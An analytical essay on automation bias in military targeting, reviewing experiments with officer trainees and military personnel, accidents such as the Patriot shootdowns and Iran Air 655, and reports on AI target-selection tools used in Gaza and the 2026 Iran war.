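People in the aircraft test were asked to reconsider an answer they had already given. A gunner watching a live video feed with computer labels, by contrast, sees the advice and the evidence at the same time. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested this situation in 2024 with 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy.

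Each trainee played a gunner who used a remote weapon to protect soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. The trainees watched 12 clips, each about 20 seconds long, in which actors played out an encounter with a stranger. They could click a mouse to fire or let the clip run to its end. They were briefed that civilians in the area also carried weapons, and were ordered to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

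In one series of clips, a stranger came out of a cabin in civilian or military clothes, holding a rifle or a camera. In the other, a man or a woman carrying a gun or a phone walked past a friendly soldier. The researchers left some clips unlabeled and added boxes and words to the rest, like those that object-recognition software produces. These labels were correct in some clips and incorrect in others. The researchers counted a decision as correct if it complied with the laws of war and the rules of engagement.

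The labels made no statistically significant difference in either series, whether the video was sharp or blurred. The object in the stranger's hand had a large effect, particularly in the cabin clips. Converted into probabilities, the published coefficients for the sharper cabin clips imply that trainees decided correctly about 93 per cent of the time when the stranger had a rifle, but shot roughly seven in ten strangers who had a camera.

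Dobos and colleagues do not establish whether the trainees mistook the camera for a rifle or recognised it but thought the stranger's approach was threatening. A correct label should have helped with the first mistake, but software that recognises objects can't correct the second. The trainees' orders depended on intent, which a label for an object doesn't show.

In the other series, the trainees were right about 95 per cent of the time, so there were few mistakes for correct labels to prevent. Wrong labels could have caused new mistakes, but the researchers detected no such effect.

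Failing to detect an effect doesn't show that there is none. For the sharper cabin clips with a camera, the margin of error on the coefficient for correct labels allows anything from about 22 to 38 per cent correct decisions, around an average of 29. The upper end would be an improvement of nine percentage points, or about nine fewer people shot out of every hundred with cameras. Dobos and colleagues do not report an equivalence test, which could have shown whether any effect was smaller than a size agreed in advance.

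They suggest that the trainees relied on their own eyes. People often prefer what they can see to second-hand information, particularly when the stakes are high. The briefing may have strengthened this preference by warning the trainees that labels could be wrong. Armed forces could easily use the same warning as a safeguard, but it might also lead soldiers to ignore correct labels. If it had that effect on the trainees, the labels did not protect the people with cameras.

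To rely on their own eyes, people must also be able to see the target. The trainees watched the stranger throughout, whereas Airwars' fictional analyst judged Christo mainly from a score and machine translations. The Australian result is therefore more relevant to a gunner or drone operator than to someone who reviews a list of names.

### Approving a strike

*Black Box Warfare* (Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky, 2026) is the largest study with military participants and the closest to a reviewer's job. The researchers built a replica of an AI decision-support system used in targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They planned to show participants simulated cases with intelligence from either AI or human analysts and see which source they deferred to more, according to the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making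 in Targeting Processes*.

Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The difference was largest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. It disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky calls this "a single study with clear limitations".

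The Israeli participants were most reluctant to act on the software's advice when many civilians might die. This is evidence against a common prediction that the advice would be most attractive in those cases. Dobos and colleagues describe the theory behind this prediction, called moral buffering, which holds that people defer to a machine partly to share the blame if things go wrong. The participants may have wanted a person to be responsible for the judgement, or may have doubted that software could assess harm to civilians.

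But approval rates alone don't show whether reviewers catch mistakes. Suppose human analysts and a program each propose 100 strikes, 20 of them on wrong targets. A reviewer approves 70 of the analysts' proposals, including 14 wrong targets, and 60 of the program's. If the ten extra refusals are all wrong targets, the reviewer approves only four of the program's wrong targets, and the reluctance has protected civilians. If they are all valid targets, the reviewer still approves 14 wrong ones and also refuses ten more valid ones.

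The reviewer's reluctance would count as algorithm aversion only if the program were at least as reliable as the analysts. If it were less reliable, approving fewer of its proposals would be good calibration. Or the reviewer might trust the program about the right amount and trust the analysts too much. To separate these explanations, researchers would need cases with known answers, including some in which the analysts are wrong.

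Even if an experiment finds that people trust software less than they trust other people, they may still trust it too much. A reviewer who approves 95 per cent of analysts' proposals and 90 per cent of a program's is more sceptical of the program. But if a fifth of the program's proposals are wrong targets, the reviewer still approves at least half of the wrong ones.

### Whether explanations help reviewers

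Shandler and colleagues also tested explainable AI, which here means the interface showed some of what a recommendation was based on. According to their abstract, which the security technologist Bruce Schneier reproduces (Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*), this reduced aversion and led participants to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. A commenter on Schneier's post adds that the explanations in the second experiment were three pieces of source data.

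If explanations make reviewers more willing to approve strikes, the value of that depends on which strikes they approve. An intercepted message or a photograph might help a reviewer notice that the program has confused two people with the same name. But three pieces of evidence that point to the same conclusion might make a wrong proposal more convincing. In Xu, Dahmani and colleagues' civilian experiment, people adopted most of the model's wrong suggestions despite its short explanations.

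The selection of evidence matters for the same reason. If a program shows only the three records that contributed most to a high score, the reviewer sees only evidence for the strike. Suppose those records are a phone call, a visit to a suspicious building and a photograph with a known fighter. The program may also hold a record that the man repairs phones for a living, which would explain all three. Seeing only the first three would give the reviewer more reason to approve a mistaken strike.

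To test whether explanations help reviewers tell valid targets from wrong ones, an experiment could give reviewers equal numbers of each, with and without explanations. Suppose reviewers without explanations approve 60 per cent of the valid targets and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. If explanations change those figures to 80 and 20 per cent, they help reviewers tell the two apart. If the figures become 80 and 50 per cent, explanations mainly make the program more persuasive. Overall approval rises from 45 per cent to 50 in the first case and 65 in the second, so a researcher who measured only approval would report less aversion to the program in both.

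Reviewers' decisions may also depend on things unrelated to the target. According to the same reader of the paper, participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes, as did men and people with conservative politics. If this second-hand summary is right, two reviewers' decisions differ partly because of their attitudes. A second reviewer might then catch the first one's mistakes, provided that their attitudes differ, but after an attack on their own country many reviewers might share the same attitudes.

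### Why the results seem to conflict

The studies measured different decisions and compared them with different things, so they can seem to disagree about whether people trust military software too much, too little or not at all.

| Participants | What they decided | Comparison | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9,000 adults in nine countries | Whether to change an aircraft identification after advice | People with different levels of AI background | Over-reliance was highest among people with a little background |
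| 236 West Point cadets | The same | 702 young civilians | Cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often |
| 81 Australian officer trainees | Whether to shoot a person in a video | Correct, incorrect and no labels | No detectable effect of labels |
| 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Whether to approve a strike | AI and human intelligence | Less approval with AI, but no gap when there was more detail |

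All three military results could describe the same officer, one who rarely changes their mind after identifying an aircraft, looks at a man in a video and ignores the label beside him, and hesitates to approve a strike because the intelligence comes from a program. The results don't show how that officer would handle a list of names with scores, where there is no first answer to defend and no image to examine.

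When people saw the advice may explain some of the difference. West Point cadets, like the doctors in the medical studies, gave their own answer first and often kept it. The Israeli participants judged intelligence that someone or something else had already put together. The West Point result is the better guide when an analyst must identify an object before seeing the program's label, while the Israeli experiment is closer to a system in which a program creates the case and the analyst only approves or rejects it.

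None of the four experiments measures complementarity, and the aircraft test could hardly have done so. Its adviser was right half the time, which is no better than a coin toss, so a skilled cadet had almost nothing to gain from it. The test can show whether people resist bad advice, but not whether they benefit from a good adviser.

The advisers' mistakes in the aircraft test may also have been easier to catch than real ones. The researchers decided at random when the advice would be wrong, so mistakes were no more likely on aircraft that were hard to recognise, and the error correlation between person and machine was about zero. Poor images and disguises often mislead both people and real classifiers. A cadet who rejects a wrong label on a clear picture of a friendly aircraft might accept the same label on a blurred one.

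### Short tests and long shifts

The West Point test took about 12 minutes, and the 12 Australian clips ran for about four minutes in total. A targeting staff may work for 12 hours and review hundreds of recommendations. Shereshevsky contrasts a staff that once identified 100 targets a year with an AI system that could generate 50 a day. Each West Point cadet saw 10 rounds in the whole experiment, a fifth of what reviewers would see in a day at that rate.

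Boredom and fatigue could make people rely on the software more as the day goes on, and a high success rate could add to this. In the aircraft test, half the advice was wrong, so participants had good reason to stay alert. If a real program were right on 98 of every 100 proposals, a reviewer who checked them all carefully would spend nearly the whole shift confirming correct proposals, and might stop checking before the next mistake. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more errors of automation bias with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied.

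Soldiers who use a program for a long time could also learn where it fails, but only if somebody tells them when it was wrong. Researchers could test this over several weeks by giving one group of analysts this feedback, withholding it from another, and comparing how many wrong targets each group approves.

The experiments also tested only errors of commission. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their test could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act when a system stays silent, because participants who received no advice could not revise their answers. The Australian clips without labels did not test omission errors either, because each showed a single stranger whom nobody could overlook. A proper test would give analysts many images in which the software had marked some launchers and missed others, and count how many of the unmarked launchers they found. It would also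 need a second group that searched the same images without software, because people miss launchers on their own too.

Participants also worked alone, whereas a strike usually passes through several people, who may correct each other or leave the checking to each other. Kahn and colleagues add that an army's procedures could require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who followed those procedures would pass on the algorithm's mistakes, even if they would have resisted them when deciding alone, as most of the cadets did. Kahn and colleagues suggest studying this with whole teams in a laboratory.

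## Accident investigations and near misses

Teams have made these decisions in combat. Software made the first mistake in three of the six cases below and people made it in the other three, including two in which nobody had a recommendation from AI.

| Case | The mistake | Who made it first | Who had better information | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tornado, 2003 | Mistaking a friendly jet for an anti-radar missile | Software | Probably headquarters, which the crew could reach only through another unit | Two dead |
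| F/A-18, 2003 | Mistaking a friendly jet for a ballistic missile | Software | Possibly the operator, who did not examine it | One dead |
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Mistaking a climbing airliner for a diving fighter | Crew | The ship's computers, for altitude but not identity | 290 dead |
| Soviet missile warning, 1983 | Mistaking sunlight on clouds for missiles | Software | The duty officer, who had indirect clues | Officer reported a false alarm |
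| Khost, 2009 | Mistaking American soldiers for the enemy | People | Nobody the platoon leader heard from | Two wounded |
| Kabul, 2021 | Mistaking an aid worker for a bomber | People | Partly the strike team, whose video showed a child | Ten dead |

### Two jets lost to Patriot missiles

Late on 22 March 2003, two days into the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry, the battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them.

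Patriot's software classified objects by how they flew and by other signs, such as whether they answered an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a jet starting its descent could match them. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

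The crew's system queried the Tornado and got no reply. The board concluded that the jet's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. The missing reply was also one of the signs the software used to classify the object, so the crew counted the same evidence twice when they took it as confirmation of that classification.

All coalition aircraft used a second, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery had not loaded it. The board counted this as a contributory factor, although a power failure that disabled the whole IFF system would have disabled that code too.

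The crew therefore had no correct information to check the software's answer against. Headquarters could probably have supplied some, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought that a wider view of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. It listed "autonomous" operation among the causes, but the term here means that the battery worked apart from its headquarters, not that the missile launched itself.

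The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Ministry of Defence reports that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. But if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting could have killed them, and firing complied with their rules of engagement.

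On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). This time the software had classified the jet as a ballistic missile and recommended firing. Brookings cites a 2019 report by the Center for Naval Analyses, a research institute, which found that the operator approved the recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him." This is closer to automation bias than the Tornado case was, because the operator apparently had information to check but didn't check it. The quotation doesn't establish whether that information would have revealed the mistake.

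Breaking Defense reports that two of the 11 Patriot launches in that war, nearly one in five, brought down allied aircraft. The system looks much more accurate when the errors are compared with the 41,000 coalition sorties in the first 30 days, which gives about one mistaken shootdown for every 20,000 flights. The crews needed to be sceptical mainly in the rare moments when the system prompted them to fire, but their training emphasised speed in those moments.

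The Army later changed its rules so that crews could engage aircraft only in manual mode. According to Brookings, crews could still use automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and typically did. The new rule therefore protects a friendly jet only if the software recognises it as an aircraft. In 2003 the software had classified both the Tornado and the F/A-18 as missiles of these types, so crews could still have engaged them in automatic mode under the new rule.

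### What Aegis showed about Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner bound for Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, write that the ship's Aegis combat system worked correctly and had identified the plane as a climbing civilian aircraft. If so, this would be a clear case of people ignoring correct information from a machine.

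The US Navy's investigation confirms only the second half of that claim. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led it, and the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains his report with comments by two higher-ranking officers. The ship's data tapes show that the plane climbed steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. But Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that Aegis was never advertised as able to identify an aircraft's type, which people had to do themselves.

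An operator labelled the plane "unknown-assumed enemy" soon after it took off. About three minutes later, another crew member wrongly labelled it an F-14 fighter on the large screen in front of the captain. By then the ship's main display did identify the aircraft, but it showed the crew member's mistake.

Aegis did have one clue that the plane could be an airliner. The plane was transmitting an IFF code in Mode III, which civilian aircraft use. But Fogarty called Mode III the least reliable of the codes because military aircraft can use it too, and Iranian ones had done so.

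The F-14 label came from a different code, Mode II, which an identification supervisor saw briefly on a separate IFF display. He had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas airport, which civilian and military aircraft shared. The plane's symbol then moved across his screen, but the area from which his equipment collected IFF replies stayed near the airport for almost 90 seconds because an operator had to move it by hand. Fogarty concluded that the signal could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, helped by weather that carried radio signals unusually far. The main Aegis computers never linked a Mode II code to the airliner.

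The supervisor saw a real signal on his display but attributed it to the wrong aircraft. This was partly a human error and partly a design problem.

The second mistake is harder to explain. When the plane was between 15 and 12 nautical miles away, a petty officer who coordinated information about aircraft began reporting that it was losing altitude. His own console would have shown it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is certain of a story unconsciously rejects or distorts data that don't fit. Fogarty also considered a simpler possibility, that the petty officer read out the plane's decreasing distance and others mistook it for the altitude.

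Three other people supported the report of a descent. Crowe noted that it wasn't clear whether they had reached that view independently. If they had first heard the report over the ship's internal circuit, their agreement added little evidence for it.

The captain's main air-defence adviser could have checked the altitude on the console in front of him, but he passed on the report of a descent instead. He later said he had "no reason to doubt" colleagues he knew to be reliable. The captain was watching the gunboats on large screens that couldn't display altitude in real time. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and sharp turns to aim the other were throwing books and equipment to the floor. The captain decided to fire between 20 and 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

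Earlier, an officer had stood up and correctly warned that the plane might be a commercial aircraft, saying "possible COMAIR", and the captain raised his hand to acknowledge it. The captain also held fire when the plane passed the 20-mile point where he had said he would engage, because nobody had detected the radar emissions he would have expected from a fighter. But F-14s can fly with their radar off, so the missing emissions couldn't rule one out.

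Two operators on a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, recalled judging the plane to be a commercial flight and telling the officer in charge of the ship's tactical decisions, who didn't recall hearing it. The captain of the *Sides* decided the plane was no threat to his ship, partly for reasons that would also have applied to an F-14, such as the plane's distance and the fighter's limited ability to attack ships. The published timeline, which has many redactions, includes no message that passed either judgement to the *Vincennes*.

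The crew's recent experience probably made them more likely to mistake the airliner for a military plane. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the region challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military planes and only two were commercial. But these figures cover only aircraft that someone had already found suspicious, and well over a thousand commercial flights crossed the region every week.

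The three senior officers who reviewed the evidence disagreed about whether the airliner would have survived if the crew had believed the correct altitude shown by Aegis. Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, wrote that the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that this one item would have changed the outcome, because the ship would still have faced an unidentified aircraft heading toward it and ignoring warnings.

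The *Vincennes* accident can't be blamed only on the sailors. Before the investigation came out, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported leaked findings that put the fault on them, but Crowe recommended showing on the large screen whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and Fogarty wanted the IFF equipment to follow a selected aircraft automatically. *Machine Failing* (2024) goes further and argues that procurement officials' and contractors' decisions about software were central to its role in both the *Vincennes* and the Patriot accidents.

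### How the Army and Navy treated automation

In a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis. Both systems can either leave the decision to fire to a person or fire by themselves unless someone stops them, but the two services chose to use these similar abilities differently.

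The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. Critics said that Patriot training consisted of rote drills and gave crews little practice in judgement. The system's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War added to the crews' trust in it. In the Navy, several sailors took part in identifying a contact, even when Aegis was in an automatic mode, and a training manual warned them that IFF equipment might be faulty. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita conclude that an organisation's rules and training can make automation bias more or less likely, but that neither the Army's approach nor the Navy's prevents every accident.

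The general conclusion is plausible, and the Tornado inquiry supports it for Patriot. The Navy half of the comparison is weaker. The training manual dates from 1991, three years after the *Vincennes* shot down the airliner, so it isn't direct evidence of what that crew had learned. The manual also requires sailors to assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and the correct IFF reply doesn't come. A Navy crew following that rule in Kuwait would also have had a reason to fire at the Tornado.

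The *Vincennes* investigation gives little sign that the crew distrusted the machine. The identification supervisor believed an IFF display, and the captain's adviser believed his colleagues. The accident is better evidence that adding people doesn't add independent checks if each person relies on the previous one's report.

### Why Petrov doubted the warning

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. It then reported four more and rated the warning as highly reliable. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty at the command centre south of Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

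Petrov explained his reasons in interviews with the Washington Post in 1999 and the BBC in 2013. He thought a real American attack would begin with far more than five missiles. He knew the system was new and didn't fully trust it. Operators who separately examined the satellite data told him they could see no missiles, although his instructions were to rely on the computer. Ground radar showed nothing either, but it couldn't have detected missiles still below the horizon.

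None of this proved the alarm was false, and Petrov said he was never completely sure. His first reason was a judgement about what an enemy would plausibly do, and it could have been wrong, since five missiles could have been the start of a larger attack. But that judgement came from a different source than the satellite data, so the sunlight that misled the software couldn't also have misled him on this point. The Patriot crew who looked for an IFF reply did not have an independent check like this.

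Petrov also had more freedom to doubt the warning than the Patriot crew did. An anti-radiation missile would have reached the crew in about a minute, while intercontinental missiles take roughly half an hour. Petrov's job was to report what he thought was happening, and others would have decided whether to retaliate. A different report might not have led to war, because his superiors might also have doubted a warning of five missiles.

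Petrov's case is the clearest of the six in which a person caught a machine's mistake. It also shows that a good outcome is weak evidence that the same rule will work in the future. An officer who dismissed every warning of a small attack for Petrov's reasons would have been right that night, but would also have dismissed a real launch of five missiles.

### Mistakes that people made on their own

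In August 2009, Ray Ramos was leading an American Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khost, Afghanistan, 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight. He describes what followed in *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026). Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, and a ricochet nearly blinded one of them.

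Everyone reached the same wrong conclusion, so nobody had correct information that could have prevailed. The three sources may also have been less independent than they seemed. Snipers who have just heard that the enemy is approaching are more likely to interpret movement as the enemy's, and a machine-gun team looking where the snipers point may also see what they expect. The intercepts could even have been accurate, and the mistake could have been connecting them to the people seen through the scopes.

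Ramos thinks AI that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. A program that recognised armed people in images probably would not have helped, because the Rangers were armed too. A better check would have been a map that warned the platoon if soldiers from their own side were where they were about to shoot. That would have required current positions, which are hard to maintain in mountains, and someone with time to look at the warning. Ramos still argues that a person should make the decision in close combat, where context and intent matter most. His account is the only one considered here, and he wrote it 17 years later.

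Much more time passed between first suspicion and launch in the Kabul strike of 29 August 2021. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport, and American forces had intelligence about a possible second attack involving a white Toyota Corolla. An American team followed such a car for about eight hours, watched its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, make stops and load containers, and concluded that he was moving explosives. Ahmadi worked for an American aid group, and the containers held water. A drone fired a missile at the car in his family's courtyard, killing him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

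Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike that autumn. He blamed mistakes in carrying it out, confirmation bias (reading new evidence as support for what one already believes) and poor communication. He also found that the video showed a child about two minutes before the launch, but said someone watching in real time could easily have missed the child. CNN reported that the CIA had warned of civilians, possibly including children, but only seconds before impact, when it was too late.

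So the strike team had some of the correct information in front of them. Detection software might have marked the child, if the image was good enough, and the mark would have been hard to overlook. But it would only have warned the team about who else might die, without correcting the belief that Ahmadi was a bomber. A program that compared the car's stops with a register of aid organisations' offices might have pointed to an innocent explanation, if the office was on the register.

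Software could also have tracked how much evidence each clue provided. Suppose that one in every 1,000 white Corollas in a city carries a bomb, and that each of four observations, such as loading heavy containers, is three times as likely if the driver is a bomber. If the observations are independent, together they multiply the odds by 81, from 1:999 to 81:999. That is a probability of about 7.5 per cent, even though all four clues point towards a bomb. These numbers are invented, and specific intelligence about a particular car would make the starting odds much higher. But a team that has picked out the wrong car may mistakenly apply those higher odds to it.

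A program that started from the team's assumption would have repeated their mistake. If someone had entered the Corolla as a suspected car bomb, a system that compared its movements with earlier attacks might have scored it highly for the same stops and containers. Said recommended that strike teams appoint somebody to challenge their assumptions. Software could help that person search for innocent explanations, but only if they were free to start from a different assumption.

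### Mistakes that crews catch

Few rescues like Petrov's become public, and his did so only in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The Register quotes a witness to what may have been another. The witness recalled a technician from Raytheon, which makes Patriot, bursting through a door and shouting "Don't shoot!"

Without records of the false warnings that crews caught, it is impossible to tell whether the two mistaken Patriot launches were two failures among three false warnings or among 300. Crews would have caught a third of the false warnings in the first case and more than 99 per cent in the second. Records are also missing when software prevents a human mistake. A planner who sees a warning about a hospital and chooses another target has no reason to write a report.

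Investigators also know the outcome, which makes the important clue easier to spot. Said's team could search the Kabul video for a child because they knew that children had died. On the *Vincennes*, the decisive fact was an altitude reading on one small display among many, and the person who needed it was fighting gunboats at the time.

Witnesses' memories can change in the same way. The air controller's supervisor on the *Vincennes* remembered the plane at 7,800 feet, an altitude that seemed to confirm the attack. The tapes show it was at that height only 33 seconds after the missile struck, as it fell into the sea. The first official account repeated the crew's mistake, and might have stood without the tapes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe told the public that the plane had been diving at between 7,000 and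 9,000 feet.

The people who write these reports often belong to the armed force that made the mistake. Crowe had given the public the wrong altitude, and a few weeks later he had to judge how much the crew's false altitude reports had mattered. His reasoning may still be right, but he had a stake in the conclusion.

The older systems also followed written rules, whereas many current programs learn from examples. After the Tornado's loss, the inquiry could examine Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile and conclude that they were too broad. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) argues that a comparable mistake could now be hidden in a model's training data or learned parameters, and spread through connected sensors before anyone could stop it. Engineers could still reproduce the mistake by running the recorded radar track through such a model. But they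 would have no written criterion to tighten, and after retraining the model they would have to test it on many other tracks to find out whether they had fixed the problem or shifted it to other tracks.

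## Reports from Gaza and Iran

Investigators of the Patriot and *Vincennes* accidents could question the crews and examine the systems' data. For the recent wars in Gaza and Iran, outsiders have relied mostly on interviews with unnamed officials, official denials and lists of the dead.

### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Much of the public information about Israel's targeting software comes from Yuval Abraham, who reports for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call. His article *'Lavender': The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza* (2024) relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI that generated targets. The Guardian published many of the same claims that day, but it had received the officers' accounts from Abraham, so its article wasn't independent confirmation.

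Abraham describes two main programs. Gospel recommends buildings to attack, and Lavender recommends people. Lavender reportedly scored Gaza's residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, based on signs such as being in a chat group with a known militant or changing phones often. Other software alerted officers when a man marked as a target entered his family home, where the army often bombed him.

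According to the officers, Lavender at its peak marked about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Staff checked a random sample of several hundred by hand and found about 90 per cent correct. After that check, about two weeks into the war, the army let officers adopt the list without examining the data behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. For junior militants, officers only had to check that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks.

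If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list weren't militants. Nobody has published how many of those people the army attacked. The checkers also had to compare the names with intelligence the army already held, which may have contained some of the same mistakes. An officer could check the target's sex correctly every time and still approve every civilian man.

The Israeli military denied the central claim. It told the Guardian that it did not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone was one. It said the "system" was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that military directives required analysts to examine each target independently. The Guardian then reported on a 2023 talk by a colonel from Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence agency. He described using machine learning to find suspected Hamas members during the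 2021 fighting, and said that people made the decisions. The talk is strong evidence that the military had used a tool of this general kind, but it doesn't show how officers used Lavender two years later.

Commanders' choices could have produced many of the mistakes even if the software worked as designed. One of Abraham's sources said the number of people marked depended on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative, and that a broad definition brought in police and civil-defence workers. Suppose 10,000 people score above 90, of whom 5 per cent are civilians, and another 20,000 score between 70 and 90, of whom 25 per cent are civilians. If commanders lowered the cut-off from 90 to 70, the number of civilians on the list would rise from 500 to 5,500 and the error rate from 5 to about 18 per cent, without any change to the software.

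Commanders also set limits on how many civilians a strike could kill. *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (New York Times, 2024) reported that an order on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian deaths in each strike, including strikes on ordinary fighters. The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said its forces had followed the law.

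Casualty totals are a poor measure of Lavender's accuracy. Abraham's sources described a limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. If a strike killed one correctly identified militant and 15 civilians, 94 per cent of the dead would be civilians even though the software had made no mistake. In 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that a classified Israeli database listed about 8,900 fighters as dead or probably dead, when Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths. The Israeli military disputed the figures. Even if they are right, they don't show how many civilians died because they were wrongly identified as militants and how many died in strikes where commanders had decided to accept civilian deaths.

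Automation bias therefore explains only part of what the officers described. A reviewer who accepts a false score despite having an hour and the original recordings trusts the software too much, and training might help. But a reviewer whose commander asks only whether the target is a man, and who answers in 20 seconds, is following orders. That reviewer needs different orders and more time. Reviewing 37,000 names takes about 200 hours at 20 seconds each and more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes each.

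Both problems may have occurred. One officer said he had more faith in a statistical mechanism than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. But Israeli personnel in the experiments approved fewer strikes when the intelligence came from software, so a general tendency to over-trust software probably isn't the whole explanation.

### Maven and Claude in the Iran war

The United States and Israel began their war on Iran on 28 February 2026, and US forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), the Maven Smart System suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance while staff planned the campaign. In Manson's *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (2026), the spokesman for US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the American operations, described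 a more modest role for AI, saying it screened incoming data so that analysts could concentrate on verification.

Accounts of what Claude did also differ. Claude is Anthropic's large language model, and staff could use it within Maven. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that it scanned and summarised documents. Lyngaas (2026) reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, citing multiple sources, that tools like Claude sifted data to flag potential targets. The difference affects which mistakes to look for. A model that summarises a file might omit a mention of a school, whereas a model that flags targets might add a site that no analyst had suspected.

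Claude wasn't the only language model involved. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes* describes a court filing in which the Pentagon's AI chief credited xAI's Grok with a part in the campaign. The filing opposed a lawsuit against xAI's data centres, so the Pentagon had a reason to stress how much it needed the model. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is moving its classified work off Anthropic's models after a dispute over limits on their use.

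Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate that "AI is not making lethal decisions." That may be true in the sense that a person approved every strike, but it leaves open how much of the target selection was done by software before that approval. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation of the Minab strike said that Maven had cut the time staff needed to prepare lists of proposed targets from hours to several minutes, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times.

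A commentary in War on the Rocks divides 24 hours by 1,000 strikes and gets about 86 seconds per targeting decision. That figure would be accurate only if one person had made all the decisions that day, one after another. Ten teams working in parallel would have had more than 14 minutes per decision, and staff had prepared many of the targets long before. No public source gives the time reviewers actually spent.

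### What happened in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, while parents were on their way to collect their children. The next day, Iranian state media reported around 150 dead, and later gave figures of 168 and 175. *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai, reports that Minab's prosecutor listed 156 dead, including 120 pupils, and that a UN fact-finding mission cited that count.

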